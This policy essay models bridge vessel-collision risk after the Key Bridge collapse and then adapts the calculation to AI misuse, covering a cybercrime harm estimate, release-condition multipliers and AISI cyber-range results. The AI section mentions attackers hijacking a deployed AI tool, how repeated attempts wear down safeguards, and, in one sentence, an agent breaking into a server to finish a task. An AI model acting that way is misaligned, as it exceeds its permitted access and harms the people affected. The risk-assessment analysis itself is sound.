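PW is the present worth of the losses, DA is the part of the disruption cost that protection could avoid, i is the yearly discount rate, and g is the yearly growth of the disruption cost after inflation. AF × DA is the expected loss per year, and dividing it by i − g turns an endless series of yearly losses into a single sum. Adding AF to the denominator makes the sum slightly smaller, because the series ends once the bridge has fallen.

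In November 2025, the Maryland Transportation Authority estimated that replacing the Key Bridge would cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. Suppose that this is the whole disruption cost, that it does not grow, and that the discount rate is 3%. With the AF of 0.002921 from the NTSB, the expected loss is $12.6 million to $15.2 million a year, and its present worth is

0.002921 / (0.002921 + 0.03) × $4.3 billion = $382 million

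at the low end of the estimate and $461 million at the high end. Protection would not remove all of this. A bridge that just meets the limit of 0.0001 still has expected losses worth $14 million to $17 million, so the benefit of bringing the Key Bridge within the limit would have been about $367 million to $444 million. Protection that cost less would have been worth buying.

This result depends heavily on the inputs. At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit drops to between $166 million and $201 million. The calculation also uses a later, higher estimate of the replacement cost. The authority's first estimate, in 2024, was $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion, which at 3% would give a benefit of only $145 million to $162 million. The new bridge will be bigger and better protected than the old one, so its price overstates what Maryland lost. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out detours and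 the closure of the port. Counting deaths would have a modest effect. At $13.2 million per life, the value the federal Transportation Department used for 2023, six deaths would add less than 2% to the low estimate of the replacement cost, and 35 deaths would add about 11%.

The same formula can test AASHTO's two limits. For a bridge as expensive as this one, at 3%, lowering the AF from 0.001 to 0.0001 is worth $124 million to $150 million, and lowering it from 0.0001 to zero is worth at most another $17 million. For a bridge with a disruption cost of $50 million, the first reduction is worth only about $1.4 million. Cost-benefit analysis therefore gives a different best AF for each bridge, depending on the cost of losing it and the cost of protecting it. Two classes with fixed limits are a crude substitute, but they are much easier to check.

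### Why limits from different industries do not compare

The best-known low frequency target comes from aviation. European and American guidance for large airliners limits each system failure that would cause a catastrophe, usually the loss of the aircraft, to about once in a billion flight hours.

| Limit | Level | Counted per | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical/essential bridge | 1 in 10,000 | bridge, per year | collapse from a vessel strike |
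| Typical bridge | 1 in 1,000 | bridge, per year | collapse from a vessel strike |
| Airliner | 1 in 1 billion | type of failure, per flight hour | catastrophic system failure |
| British nuclear site, individual | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | person, per year | death from an accident at the site |
| British nuclear site, society | unacceptable above 1 in 100,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million | site, per year | accident that kills at least 100 people |

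The airliner limit is 100,000 times smaller than the one for critical bridges, but it applies per flight hour rather than per year. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, it comes to three in a million per year, which is about 33 times stricter than the bridge limit. It also covers only one type of failure. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 types of potentially catastrophic failure, so together the limits allow three losses in 10,000 aircraft-years. This is three times laxer than the limit for a critical bridge, which covers ship and barge strikes on all of its piers.

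None of these conversions is the right one, because an aircraft and a bridge carry different numbers of people, and a bridge can fall for reasons other than ship collisions. The same number can also represent different risks. One in 10,000 is both the limit for a critical bridge and the point at which the British regulator considers a person's risk unacceptable, but a commuter crossing a bridge at that limit faces a risk about 500 times lower.

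The unit of a limit also determines how many failures it permits as use grows. A limit per flight hour permits twice as many accidents when airlines fly twice as much, whereas a yearly limit on bridge collapses stays the same when ship traffic doubles, so the chance of a collapse per passage has to halve. At the Key Bridge's traffic of 3,775 passages a year, a limit of 0.0001 collapses a year is equivalent to one collapse in 38 million passages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats setting risk criteria for advanced AI as an unsolved problem. Choosing the unit is part of that problem, because a limit per million requests would permit more misuse failures as a system became popular, while a yearly limit would not.

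The aviation number also differs from the bridge number in that it was derived from a total. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by system failures. New designs were required to do no worse, so the limit for all systems together was one serious accident per 10 million hours. Dividing that by an assumed 100 types of failure gave a limit of one per billion hours for each type. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but readers can see what total the individual limits are meant to add up to.

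### From one bridge to a hundred

The bridge code does the same within a single bridge. As Knott (1990) explains in *Vessel Collision Design of Movable Bridges*, the limit applies to the whole structure, and the designer divides it among the piers and spans that a ship could hit. If a limit of 0.0001 a year is split equally among four piers, each pier gets 0.000025. If each pier had its own fixed limit instead, a bridge with more piers could be more dangerous and still comply.

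The code does not apply this reasoning to the country. Each bridge has its own limit, and the total is whatever the bridges add up to. Jimenez and colleagues worked out the total for the 105 American bridges with enough large-ship traffic to pose a credible risk. If every one of them had an AF of exactly 0.0001, the sum would be

105 × 0.0001 = 0.0105

collapses a year, or about one a century. If they were all typical bridges at 0.001, it would be about one a decade. AASHTO's commentary does not mention any such total.

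Most of these bridges are probably not exactly at the limit. The study could not calculate their AFs because the strength of their piers is not public. For 54 of them, it estimated more than one strike by a large ship per 1,000 years. The Huey P. Long Bridge in Louisiana was the most exposed, at one strike every 17 years. For all 54 together, the study estimated a 0.435 chance of at least one strike in a year, and concluded that we should expect one every 2.3 years.

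The second figure does not follow from the first. The authors obtained 2.3 by dividing 1 by 0.435, which treats a probability as a frequency. The study assumes a Poisson process (independent strikes at a steady rate), so the frequency is

λ = −ln(1 − 0.435) = 0.57

strikes a year, or one every 1.75 years. The study's list of individual bridges supports this, since its 54 rates add up to 0.56. The figure of 2.3 years is the average gap between calendar years with at least one strike. The correct interval is about a quarter shorter.

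The study makes a second, more important slip when it states that its ten most exposed bridges would need a 1.7% to 5.6% chance of collapse per strike to meet the AASHTO standard. These percentages fit the limit of 0.001 for typical bridges, but the study uses a limit of 0.0001 everywhere else, which would make them ten times smaller, or 0.17% to 0.56%. At 0.17%, the Huey P. Long Bridge could collapse in only one of every 588 strikes. By comparison, the NTSB's figures for the Key Bridge imply a chance of about 10%.

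If that 10% held for all 54 bridges, there would be 0.057 collapses a year, or one in about 17 years. This is only an illustration, because some of the bridges have much stronger piers or protective islands, but the historical rate is not far from it. *Ship & Barge Collisions with Bridges* (Knott, Nichol and Winters, 2013) lists 19 American collapses from 1964 to 2012, which killed 124 people, although ten killed no one. Barges caused many of these, and some of the bridges carried railroads, but large merchant ships brought down the Sidney Lanier Bridge in 1972, the Benjamin Harrison Bridge in 1977 and the Sunshine Skyway in 1980. With the Key Bridge in 2024, that makes four in the 61 years from 1964 to 2024, or one in 15 years. Four events are too few to confirm the estimate, but they suggest a rate several times higher than the one collapse a century that full compliance would allow.

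Jimenez and colleagues make a less convincing comparison with history. They cite 17 collapses between 1960 and 2011 as one every 2.4 years, and consider this consistent with their own estimate of one strike every 2.3 years. The period is 51 years long, not the 41 they write, so the historical rate is one every three years. That rate also counts collapses, including those caused by barges, while their estimate counts strikes by large ships, most of which would not bring a bridge down.

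The strike estimate may be far too low. The NTSB's count of about 15 strikes a year is about 26 times the study's estimate of 0.57. Part of the gap exists because the two figures count different things. About a quarter of the strikes on the NTSB's list came from misjudged clearances, and the study covers only piers near the channel at 54 bridges. Many of the recorded strikes may also have been light contacts. But the gap is so large that the study's total is a poor guide to how often ships touch bridges, whatever it shows about serious collisions.

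A government could instead set a limit on total collapses first, as the aviation authorities did, and then derive the limit for each bridge. To expect no more than one collapse in 1,000 years among the 105 bridges, it would have to limit each bridge to about 0.00001 collapses a year, a tenth of the current limit, and lower that limit whenever someone built another bridge. It could also divide the total unequally among the bridges. Ten bridges account for 52% of the expected strikes in the study, and three on the Mississippi in Louisiana account for 24%, so protecting those first would probably reduce the total most for the money.

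This would require someone to be in charge of the national total. In 1983, a National Research Council committee found that no agency was responsible for protecting bridges from ships. AASHTO has since set limits for the owner of each new bridge to meet, but no one has set a limit for the country as a whole.

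## Why older bridges were never made to meet the target

AASHTO's two limits apply to new bridges. The Key Bridge opened 14 years before AASHTO published them, and no law required its owner to find out how far its risk of collapse exceeded them.

### How the guide became law for new bridges

AASHTO is an association of state transportation departments, so its publications have no legal force of their own. It copied the provisions for new bridges from its 1991 guide on vessel collisions into the *LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, a general design code first published in 1994. The current edition of that code dates from December 2024, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NTSB Urges Risk Assessments for 68 U.S. Bridges*. A federal regulation makes the code, and therefore these provisions, compulsory for new bridges on the National Highway System, which consists of the interstates and other major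 roads. New bridges elsewhere only have to follow state law.

The 1991 guide recommended the Method II calculation for existing bridges, and the second edition repeated the advice in 2009. AASHTO wrote that the calculation would show owners which dangers needed action soon and let them budget for the rest. Maryland had every opportunity to know about this advice. The NTSB points out that the state's highway administration sat on the committee that developed the 2009 edition, and that the Key Bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, belonged to the AASHTO subcommittee on bridges.

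The federal government could not make the advice mandatory. The NTSB explains that, under section 144(h) of the federal highway law, FHWA can require assessments of existing bridges only to establish how much live load they can carry. Live load is weight that comes and goes, mainly traffic. The agency can therefore require a state to calculate whether an old bridge can carry a 40-ton truck, but not whether it can withstand a collision with a 100,000-ton ship.

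The same limit on federal power seems to apply to newer bridges once they open. The guide tells designers to allow for growth in the number and size of ships over a bridge's life. If they forecast too little growth, FHWA has no evident power to make the owner repeat the calculation.

Two earlier NTSB requests to have older bridges checked did not lead to a rule requiring owners to calculate an AF. After the Sunshine Skyway collapse, the NTSB asked FHWA to find out which existing bridges in ports and harbors lacked adequate pier protection. FHWA lists the results as a regulation, a technical advisory and a new entry on pier protection in the National Bridge Inventory, the federal database of bridge conditions. In 2002, barges brought down part of the Interstate 40 bridge in Oklahoma, killing 14 people. The NTSB then asked FHWA to include the probability of events such as vessel strikes in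 the rating it used to rank bridges for repair or replacement. FHWA lists the result as the 2009 edition of the guide, which has a new measure of how effective a bridge's pier protection is.

### What the inspectors checked

Federal standards do require owners to inspect their bridges. At least every two years, inspectors must get within arm's length of any steel member whose failure could bring a bridge down. The last such inspection of the Key Bridge, in May 2023, found no deficiencies.

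Inspectors rated the pier protection as good, which meant only that it had not deteriorated. The dolphins still met their original specifications, which engineers wrote for the ships of the 1970s. According to the NTSB, the Dali hit Pier 17 with more than four times the force the pier could withstand from the side.

After the Blue Nagoya, a ship about a tenth as heavy as the Dali, wrecked the fender at Pier 17, the authority rebuilt it to the original design criteria. That earlier strike could have prompted someone to ask whether the protection was still adequate.

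Ships then outgrew the bridge. When it opened, the largest container ships were about 700 feet long. The Dali was nearly 300 feet longer, and some ships now exceed 1,300 feet. The biggest carry more than 20,000 standard containers, compared with 500 to 800 in the 1950s. The expansion of the Panama Canal in 2016 let much larger ships take that route to the American east coast. Cargo passing through Baltimore rose 72% between 2013 and 2023, from 27.6 million to 47.4 million metric tons, while the total for all American ports rose 17%.

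At the same speed, a ship ten times as heavy carries ten times as much energy, which a fender or dolphin has to absorb. By the code's formula, it would hit the pier with about 3.2 times as much force. Bigger ships therefore raise a bridge's AF even if the bridge doesn't deteriorate.

The harbor safety committee that heard the owner's warning in 2006 discussed ship size for several years, but the NTSB found that nothing came of these discussions. The committee's members included the bridge's owner, the Coast Guard, the Army Corps of Engineers and the harbor pilots. Each was responsible for part of the problem, such as the channel, the ships or the piers, and none had a duty to calculate the combined risk.

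### From 176 bridges to 68

After the collapse, the NTSB looked for other bridges in the same position. FHWA and the states identified 176 bridges in 26 states that cross waterways used by ocean-going ships. Such ships had hit 40 of them between 2002 and 2023.

The NTSB selected bridges that opened before 1996, because a bridge already in design or under construction in 1991 probably did not follow the new guide. Of these, it kept only those with piers in the water and at least 80 feet of clearance, about the minimum for a loaded tanker or bulk carrier. This left 95 bridges. It added six from a separate list of 224 bridges owned by the Army Corps of Engineers.

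The board then checked the traffic under these 101 bridges and dropped those with fewer than 100 passages a year by ocean-going ships, a cutoff it chose by engineering judgment. That left 72 bridges. The owners of four had recently assessed the bridges' vulnerability and had protection under way or planned. These four were the western span of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, the two spans of the Delaware Memorial Bridge, and the Blatnik Bridge between Minnesota and Wisconsin. Nobody had calculated an AF from recent traffic for the other 68.

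The list of 68 bridges is a reasonable first selection, but it is incomplete. It omits the Tacony-Palmyra Bridge on the Delaware River, which a bulk carrier hit on November 12, 2026, leaving the movable span temporarily unable to close (Schuler, 2026, *Singapore-Flagged Bulk Carrier Strikes Delaware River Bridge, Coast Guard Investigating*).

Half of the 68 bridges are classed as critical/essential and half as typical, and the reason for a bridge's class is sometimes hard to see. The Bourne and Sagamore bridges in Massachusetts have the same owner, date from the same year and cross the same canal to Cape Cod. Yet the Bourne is classed as critical/essential and the Sagamore as typical, so the Sagamore's AF limit is ten times the Bourne's.

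In March 2025 the NTSB asked the 30 owners to calculate the AF of each bridge and report whether it exceeded the limit. For each bridge that did, it asked the owner to prepare and carry out a plan to reduce the risk, with help from FHWA, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so the owners were free to refuse.

### What the owners found

None of them did. By November 25, 2025, about eight months later, the owners had finished the calculation for 36 bridges and were still working on 32, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* (2025). Twenty-two of the 36 were under the limit and 14 were over it.

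| Bridge over the limit | State | Year built | Limit (collapses per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronado | California | 1969 | 0.0001 |
| Greater New Orleans | Louisiana | 1957 | 0.0001 |
| Crescent City Connection | Louisiana | 1985 | 0.0001 |
| Bay Bridge, eastbound | Maryland | 1951 | 0.0001 |
| Bay Bridge, westbound | Maryland | 1973 | 0.0001 |
| Newark Bay | New Jersey | 1955 | 0.0001 |
| Walt Whitman | Pennsylvania | 1957 | 0.0001 |
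| Benjamin Franklin | Pennsylvania | 1926 | 0.0001 |
| Huey P. Long | Louisiana | 1936 | 0.001 |
| Gramercy | Louisiana | 1989 | 0.001 |
| Sunshine | Louisiana | 1963 | 0.001 |
| Seaway International | New York | 1958 | 0.001 |
| Detroit Avenue | Ohio | 1917 | 0.001 |
| Carnegie Avenue | Ohio | 1932 | 0.001 |

In July 2026, a consultant's study found that the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan was under the limit, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026).

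The table leaves out the most useful number, because the NTSB published only whether each bridge was over or under, and not its AF. A bridge slightly above the limit and one at 30 times the limit look the same. We can still work out a minimum. If all 14 bridges were only just over their limits, their combined AF would be

8 × 0.0001 + 6 × 0.001 = 0.0068

or one collapse in about 147 years. The true figure must be higher, and the six typical bridges account for most of this minimum because their limit is ten times looser. The Huey P. Long Bridge is one of them. At the Johns Hopkins estimate of one strike every 17 years, a limit of 0.001 would allow it to collapse in one of every 59 strikes, and its owner's calculation puts it above even that limit.

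A bridge's age is a poor guide to its AF. The Brooklyn Bridge, from 1883, is under the limit, as are the Williamsburg and Manhattan bridges, while the Gramercy Bridge, from 1989, is over it. The replacement for the Sunshine Skyway, from 1986, also predates the guide and is under the limit. Its builders learned from the first bridge's collapse. They put islands around the main piers and dolphins up to 60 feet across beside the others, and designed the largest dolphins to stop a loaded 23,000-ton ship at 10 knots. An exemption based on construction date therefore covers both very safe and dangerous bridges, which can be distinguished only by calculation.

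These results need some caution, partly because the owners did the calculations themselves or hired consultants, and the NTSB did not check them. The published results have already changed. The board's final report, dated November 18, 2025, listed the New Jersey Turnpike Authority among the owners whose bridges were all under the limit, but a week later the result for its Newark Bay Bridge was over the limit. At its meeting on the report, the board also mistakenly named the Betsy Ross Bridge instead of the Benjamin Franklin Bridge as over the limit. The method also has problems, as shown by the huge differences between the code's results and the Florida results for the LA-1 Bridge.

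### What protection costs

After several accidents at the Delaware Memorial Bridge, its owner commissioned studies in 2019 and decided to add eight rock-filled dolphins, each 80 feet across. The NTSB puts the construction cost at about $90 million to $100 million, and warns that costs at one bridge can't be applied directly to another.

At a discount rate of 3%, bringing the Key Bridge within the limit was worth at least $145 million, even by the authority's first estimate of the replacement cost, so similar protection would have been a good investment if it had been enough. At the same price per bridge, protecting 14 bridges would cost between $1.3 billion and $1.4 billion, and some owners have yet to report.

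Owners can also ask for cheaper measures, such as lower speed limits, tugs beside large ships or a ban on night passages. Slower ships hit with less force, although they can be harder to steer. The NTSB has asked 20 owners to consider warning systems for drivers, which would save lives without lowering the AF.

### The case for leaving old bridges alone

The main argument against making older bridges meet the target is the cost. The United States has about 624,000 public road bridges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highway Bridges* (2026), and about 42,000 of them are in poor condition. Most of these are much smaller than the bridges on the NTSB's list, but a state that spends $100 million on dolphins can't spend that money on them. Owners also have to consider other hazards, and a rule for ship collisions could move money away from worse ones. Floods that wash away foundations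 bring down more American bridges than ships do, and in some states earthquakes are a greater concern.

Changing the rules after construction would also be a problem. The Key Bridge's designers followed the code of their time and added protection it did not require. If every new edition of a code applied to all existing bridges, each revision would immediately put thousands of owners in breach. Code writers might then hesitate to make standards stricter, which would make new bridges less safe. Making a pier strong enough, or placing it farther from the channel, is also much cheaper before it is built.

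The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that Maryland's authority had no reason not to have done the assessment before. In a statement quoted by the trade magazine ENR, the authority instead put all the blame on the ship and on grossly negligent conduct by the companies behind it. This may turn out to be right about legal liability, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to protect a bridge, since an AF counts expected collapses regardless of who is to blame, and the authority had far more influence over the strength of its piers than over the wiring of passing ships.

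### The case for compulsory assessment

Cost and fairness are strong arguments against requiring owners to rebuild older bridges, but much weaker arguments against requiring them to calculate the AF. An assessment requires traffic records, drawings and an engineer's time, and it doesn't put anyone in breach of a construction standard. An owner with limited funds needs the AF to judge whether ships are a more urgent problem than floods or other hazards at a particular bridge.

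The method's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes it hard to justify spending $100 million because of it. But the estimate is good enough to pick out the bridges that deserve a closer study, better data or a speed limit in the meantime.

Owners had no duty to do the calculation for older bridges, and 34 years after AASHTO first recommended it, the owners of only four of the NTSB's 72 bridges had a recent assessment and a plan to act on it. Then the board published a list of bridges by name, and within eight months owners had results for 36 of them. This response shows that the calculation was feasible all along. It doesn't prove that a public list alone would work, because the collapse in Baltimore must account for part of the response. Waiting for a disaster to motivate owners is a poor policy, because the attention may fade before the remaining owners finish.

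Some owners may have had a legal reason not to assess their bridges. If a bridge collapses, a high estimated annual frequency of collapse (AF) in the agency's files becomes evidence in a lawsuit, especially if the agency had no money to act on it. A general duty to assess would remove much of this incentive, because owners could no longer protect themselves by not knowing the risk.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 3663, would create such a duty. As summarized by the website Congress Docket, it would require a Method II assessment of bridges over navigable waters that were built before 1996, as a condition of federal highway funds. An owner whose bridge exceeded the limit would have a year to develop and carry out a plan to reduce the risk. From October 1, 2026, an owner who missed that deadline without an extension would lose access to federal grants for that bridge. The results would go into the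 National Bridge Inventory, except for details that could help an attacker. The bill would also authorize $500 million in grants for assessments and protection through 2030, enough for about five projects on the scale of the one at the Delaware Memorial Bridge.

The bill goes beyond assessment by requiring owners to carry out their plans, but it lets them choose the measures. As summarized, it also covers far more than the NTSB's 68 bridges because it sets no minimum for ship traffic or clearance. Adding the NTSB's filters would spare owners of small bridges a pointless calculation. Congress.wiki lists the bill as referred to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, where it remained in March 2026.

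### When a required review does not happen

A legal duty does not guarantee that anyone will do the work. On September 4, 2026, the Coast Guard released the report of an inquiry it had opened after the Key Bridge collapse. The inquiry assessed 11 ports, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard releases report on Ports and Waterways Safety Act* (2026). At eight of them, people named a ship hitting a bridge as a worst-case scenario, more often than any other event.

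Coast Guard rules require a review of critical waterways at least every five years. But *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that 18 of the 41 port zones in the inquiry's survey had no record of completing one since 2015. Some of these zones may have done a review and lost track of it, since the inquiry recommended a central place to store completed assessments. A staff shortage is a likelier explanation for most of the missing records, since the program responsible for the reviews was short of 57 positions, or 31% of its staff.

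These reviews cover waterways, not the strength of piers, so completing them would not have produced the Key Bridge's AF, though they might have recorded that ships had outgrown the port's bridges. Judging by these reviews, a bridge assessment rule would need a deadline, a public record of who has met it, and enough engineers to read the results.

### Where California ordered retrofits

In 1986 California required local governments in its most dangerous seismic zone to list the unreinforced masonry buildings in their areas and adopt a program to reduce the risk, but let each government decide whether to make owners strengthen the buildings. Owners strengthened or demolished a much larger share of them in cities that ordered the work than in cities that left it voluntary. Bridge owners are public agencies and may respond better than private landlords, but the California results are still a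 reason to doubt that identifying dangerous bridges is enough to get them strengthened.

The state went further with hospitals. A 1973 law, passed after an earthquake wrecked several hospitals near Los Angeles, set strict standards for new hospital buildings but exempted existing ones, much as the bridge code later did. In 1994 the Northridge earthquake badly damaged many of the older buildings, while those built under the 1973 law held up much better. The legislature then gave existing hospitals until 2008 to strengthen or replace the buildings most likely to collapse, or stop using them for acute care, and until 2030 to make sure the rest could keep working after an earthquake.

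The cost was so high that the legislature later extended the first deadline several times. Even so, hospitals had to identify their weakest buildings and plan for each one, which most bridge owners did not do until 2025. California could enforce this because hospitals need a state license to operate. FHWA does not license bridges, so Congress would have to enforce a similar requirement through the conditions it attaches to highway money.

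## Applying the same calculation to AI misuse

Engineers who calculate an AF know what they are counting, because it is easy to tell whether a bridge has fallen and whether a ship knocked it down. AI misuse has no event this clear. Tricking a chatbot into swearing and using a model to break into a hospital's network would each count as one failure under a limit on "misuse" in general.

### Defining the event

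Sometimes the attacker's target is a deployed AI system, which then corresponds to the bridge. This was partly the case in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own. A company in this position is much like a bridge owner, since it decides what the tool can reach and how well to protect it.

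When someone uses an AI model to harm third parties, the model is more like the ship than the bridge. If a criminal breaks into a hospital's network with the help of a coding model, the hospital is the bridge and the model's developer is the shipbuilder. The developer doesn't know which networks criminals will attack or how well defended those networks are. Criminals can also use the model against thousands of targets, so the AF of a single bridge is the wrong measure to copy. The developer would need to know how many collapses all its ships cause in a year, and the American bridge codes set no limit on that total.

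A fair count for the developer also includes only the failures that its model adds. The criminal might have broken into the hospital without AI, and nobody can observe how many failures there would have been without the model. An AF needs no such correction, because no bridge would fall to a ship if there were no ships.

Harm that an AI agent starts by itself, such as breaking into a server to finish a task, is not a misuse failure. It may need its own limit, but the calculation would start from the agent's behavior rather than the number of attackers. If an attacker hijacks an agent and the agent does more damage than the attacker planned, the event still counts as a misuse failure.

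A definition also needs a minimum level of harm, and two American laws provide one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore count every incident in which an outsider uses its model against the developer's intent, the model contributes materially to the harm, and the harm exceeds one of those levels. It would also need a rule for grouping attacks, such as counting all those in one campaign as a single incident. The operator of a deployed tool could count every forbidden action that an outsider makes the tool carry out and that causes a loss above a stated sum.

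Few companies could fill in such a definition today. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### The bridge factors and their AI counterparts

The table sets each factor of the bridge formula beside its nearest equivalent.

| Bridge factor | Attack on a deployed AI system | Use of a model against third parties |
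|---|---|---|
| N, ships passing per year | inputs the system reads per year | requests to the model per year |
| PA, chance that a ship strays | share of inputs that are attacks | share of requests that are attempts at misuse |
| PG, chance that a stray ship reaches a pier | none | none |
| PC, chance that the pier falls | chance that an attack past the safeguards causes the defined harm | chance that the victim's defenses fail |
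| PF, effect of protection | share of attempts that get past the safeguards | share of attempts that get past the safeguards |
| none | none | failures that would have happened without the model |

N is the easiest term to measure, as it is for bridges. A company that runs its own model can log every request, but nobody can count the uses of a model whose weights people have downloaded.

N × PA gives the number of attempts per year. The code's corrections to PA for bends and currents have no AI counterpart, because they describe how a waterway affects a ship that nobody is trying to crash. The base rate has an AI counterpart only in form, because people decide whether to attack a system, and more of them will try once they hear that an attack works.

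PG disappears altogether, because an attacker picks a target instead of drifting into one.

PC, the probability that a bridge collapses when struck, has a counterpart in AI misuse, but it can't be calculated the same way. Engineers compare the force of a collision with the strength of a pier in the same units. An AI system's resistance to a cleverly worded request has no unit, so testers have to attack the system and count how often they succeed.

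The analogy is most misleading for PF. A dolphin that blocks 28% of the approaches to a pier lowers the AF by 28%, because a ship that hits the dolphin doesn't back up and try another angle. Attackers do. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Multiplying the factors works only if changing one has little effect on the others. Better bridge protection doesn't bring more ships into the channel, but a stronger AI safeguard can lead attackers to make more attempts, which cancels part of the benefit.

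### An estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues made a calculation of this kind for cybercrime. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI word their capability thresholds differently, and the study translates them into a common unit, expected annual harm. For each type of attack, or pathway,

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the AI-assisted total minus the baseline, summed over all pathways. A multiplier then adjusts this sum for the release condition.

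The baseline is $500 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues took from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures on security spending. It includes the cost of defense but not stolen intellectual property. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the baseline.

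The study divides the baseline among ten pathways. For each, it assumes that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds a certain percentage of new attempts. For phishing, the result is

80,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Added attempts | Success rate of added attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
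|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.20 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.20 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.00 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.00 billion |
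| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.00 billion |
| Unknown software flaws, hardened targets | 2,500 | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |
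| Total | | | | | $67.90 billion |

The first four rows are low-skill crime, and they account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total.

The authors state repeatedly that most of these inputs are their own priors. They chose the ten rows so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, so low-skill crime's large share of the total is a modeling choice and not a finding. The rows also overlap, because criminals use stolen passwords to plant ransomware.

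Only the 60% in the two large-firm rows comes from a test of the model, which took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. This figure has surprisingly little effect on the total, which would be $49.9 billion for a model that failed every attempt and $79.9 billion for one that always succeeded. By this calculation, even a model with no measured ability to take over a network would exceed $1 billion of added harm by a factor of about 50.

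The paper also estimates this success rate by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, taken from an expert study by the nonprofit SaferAI. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the test result, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

The choice of what to subtract matters more. The table counts only new attempts, so it leaves out any gain existing criminals get from the model. If their success rates on the first six pathways rose to those of the new attempts, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion, and the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

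Defensive use of AI would reduce the harm, but the study sets this effect to zero. In the study's judgment, defenders' AI is most mature against phishing and common malware, where the estimated harm is largest. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI canceled half of the low-skill harm, and to about $18.25 billion if it canceled all of it.

### How much safer restricted access would have to be

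To compare release conditions, the authors give public access a multiplier of 1 and scale the others from it.

| Release condition | Multiplier, from the least to the most capable attackers | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 for all | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 for all | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
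| Internal use | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Downloadable weights score highest because people can copy the model, retrain it, and remove its safeguards. For vetted customers, the multiplier rises with the attacker's ability, since a petty criminal will usually fail an identity check, while a government can set up a front company.

The authors then worked out how far exposure would have to fall for the added harm to stay under $1 billion a year:

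$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147

or about 1.5% of public access. With the low and high ends of the baseline estimate, the answer would be 7.4% or 0.74%.

Vetted access passes this test easily in the table, at about 0.5% of public exposure. But nobody has measured the multipliers, which the paper describes as targets for an audit. The result is fragile. If vetting let through 2% of low-skill harm, instead of the 0.1% to 0.5% the paper assumes, the total for vetted customers would be about $1.2 billion.

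The $1 billion limit in the California law refers to damage from a single incident, while the study adds up the damage from a year of mostly small crimes. The study acknowledges this and uses the figure only as an order of magnitude. A yearly total above the limit does not show whether a model is likely to cause an incident that meets the legal definition.

### How fast the capability input moves

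The 60% is based on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that measures models' hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first time any model completed the whole range.

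| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
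| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

When AISI retested Mythos Preview after its first report, the success rate doubled. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that two versions of the model had the same name, an early one and a much stronger one. Using six solutions instead of three changes the result of the harm calculation by $9 billion a year.

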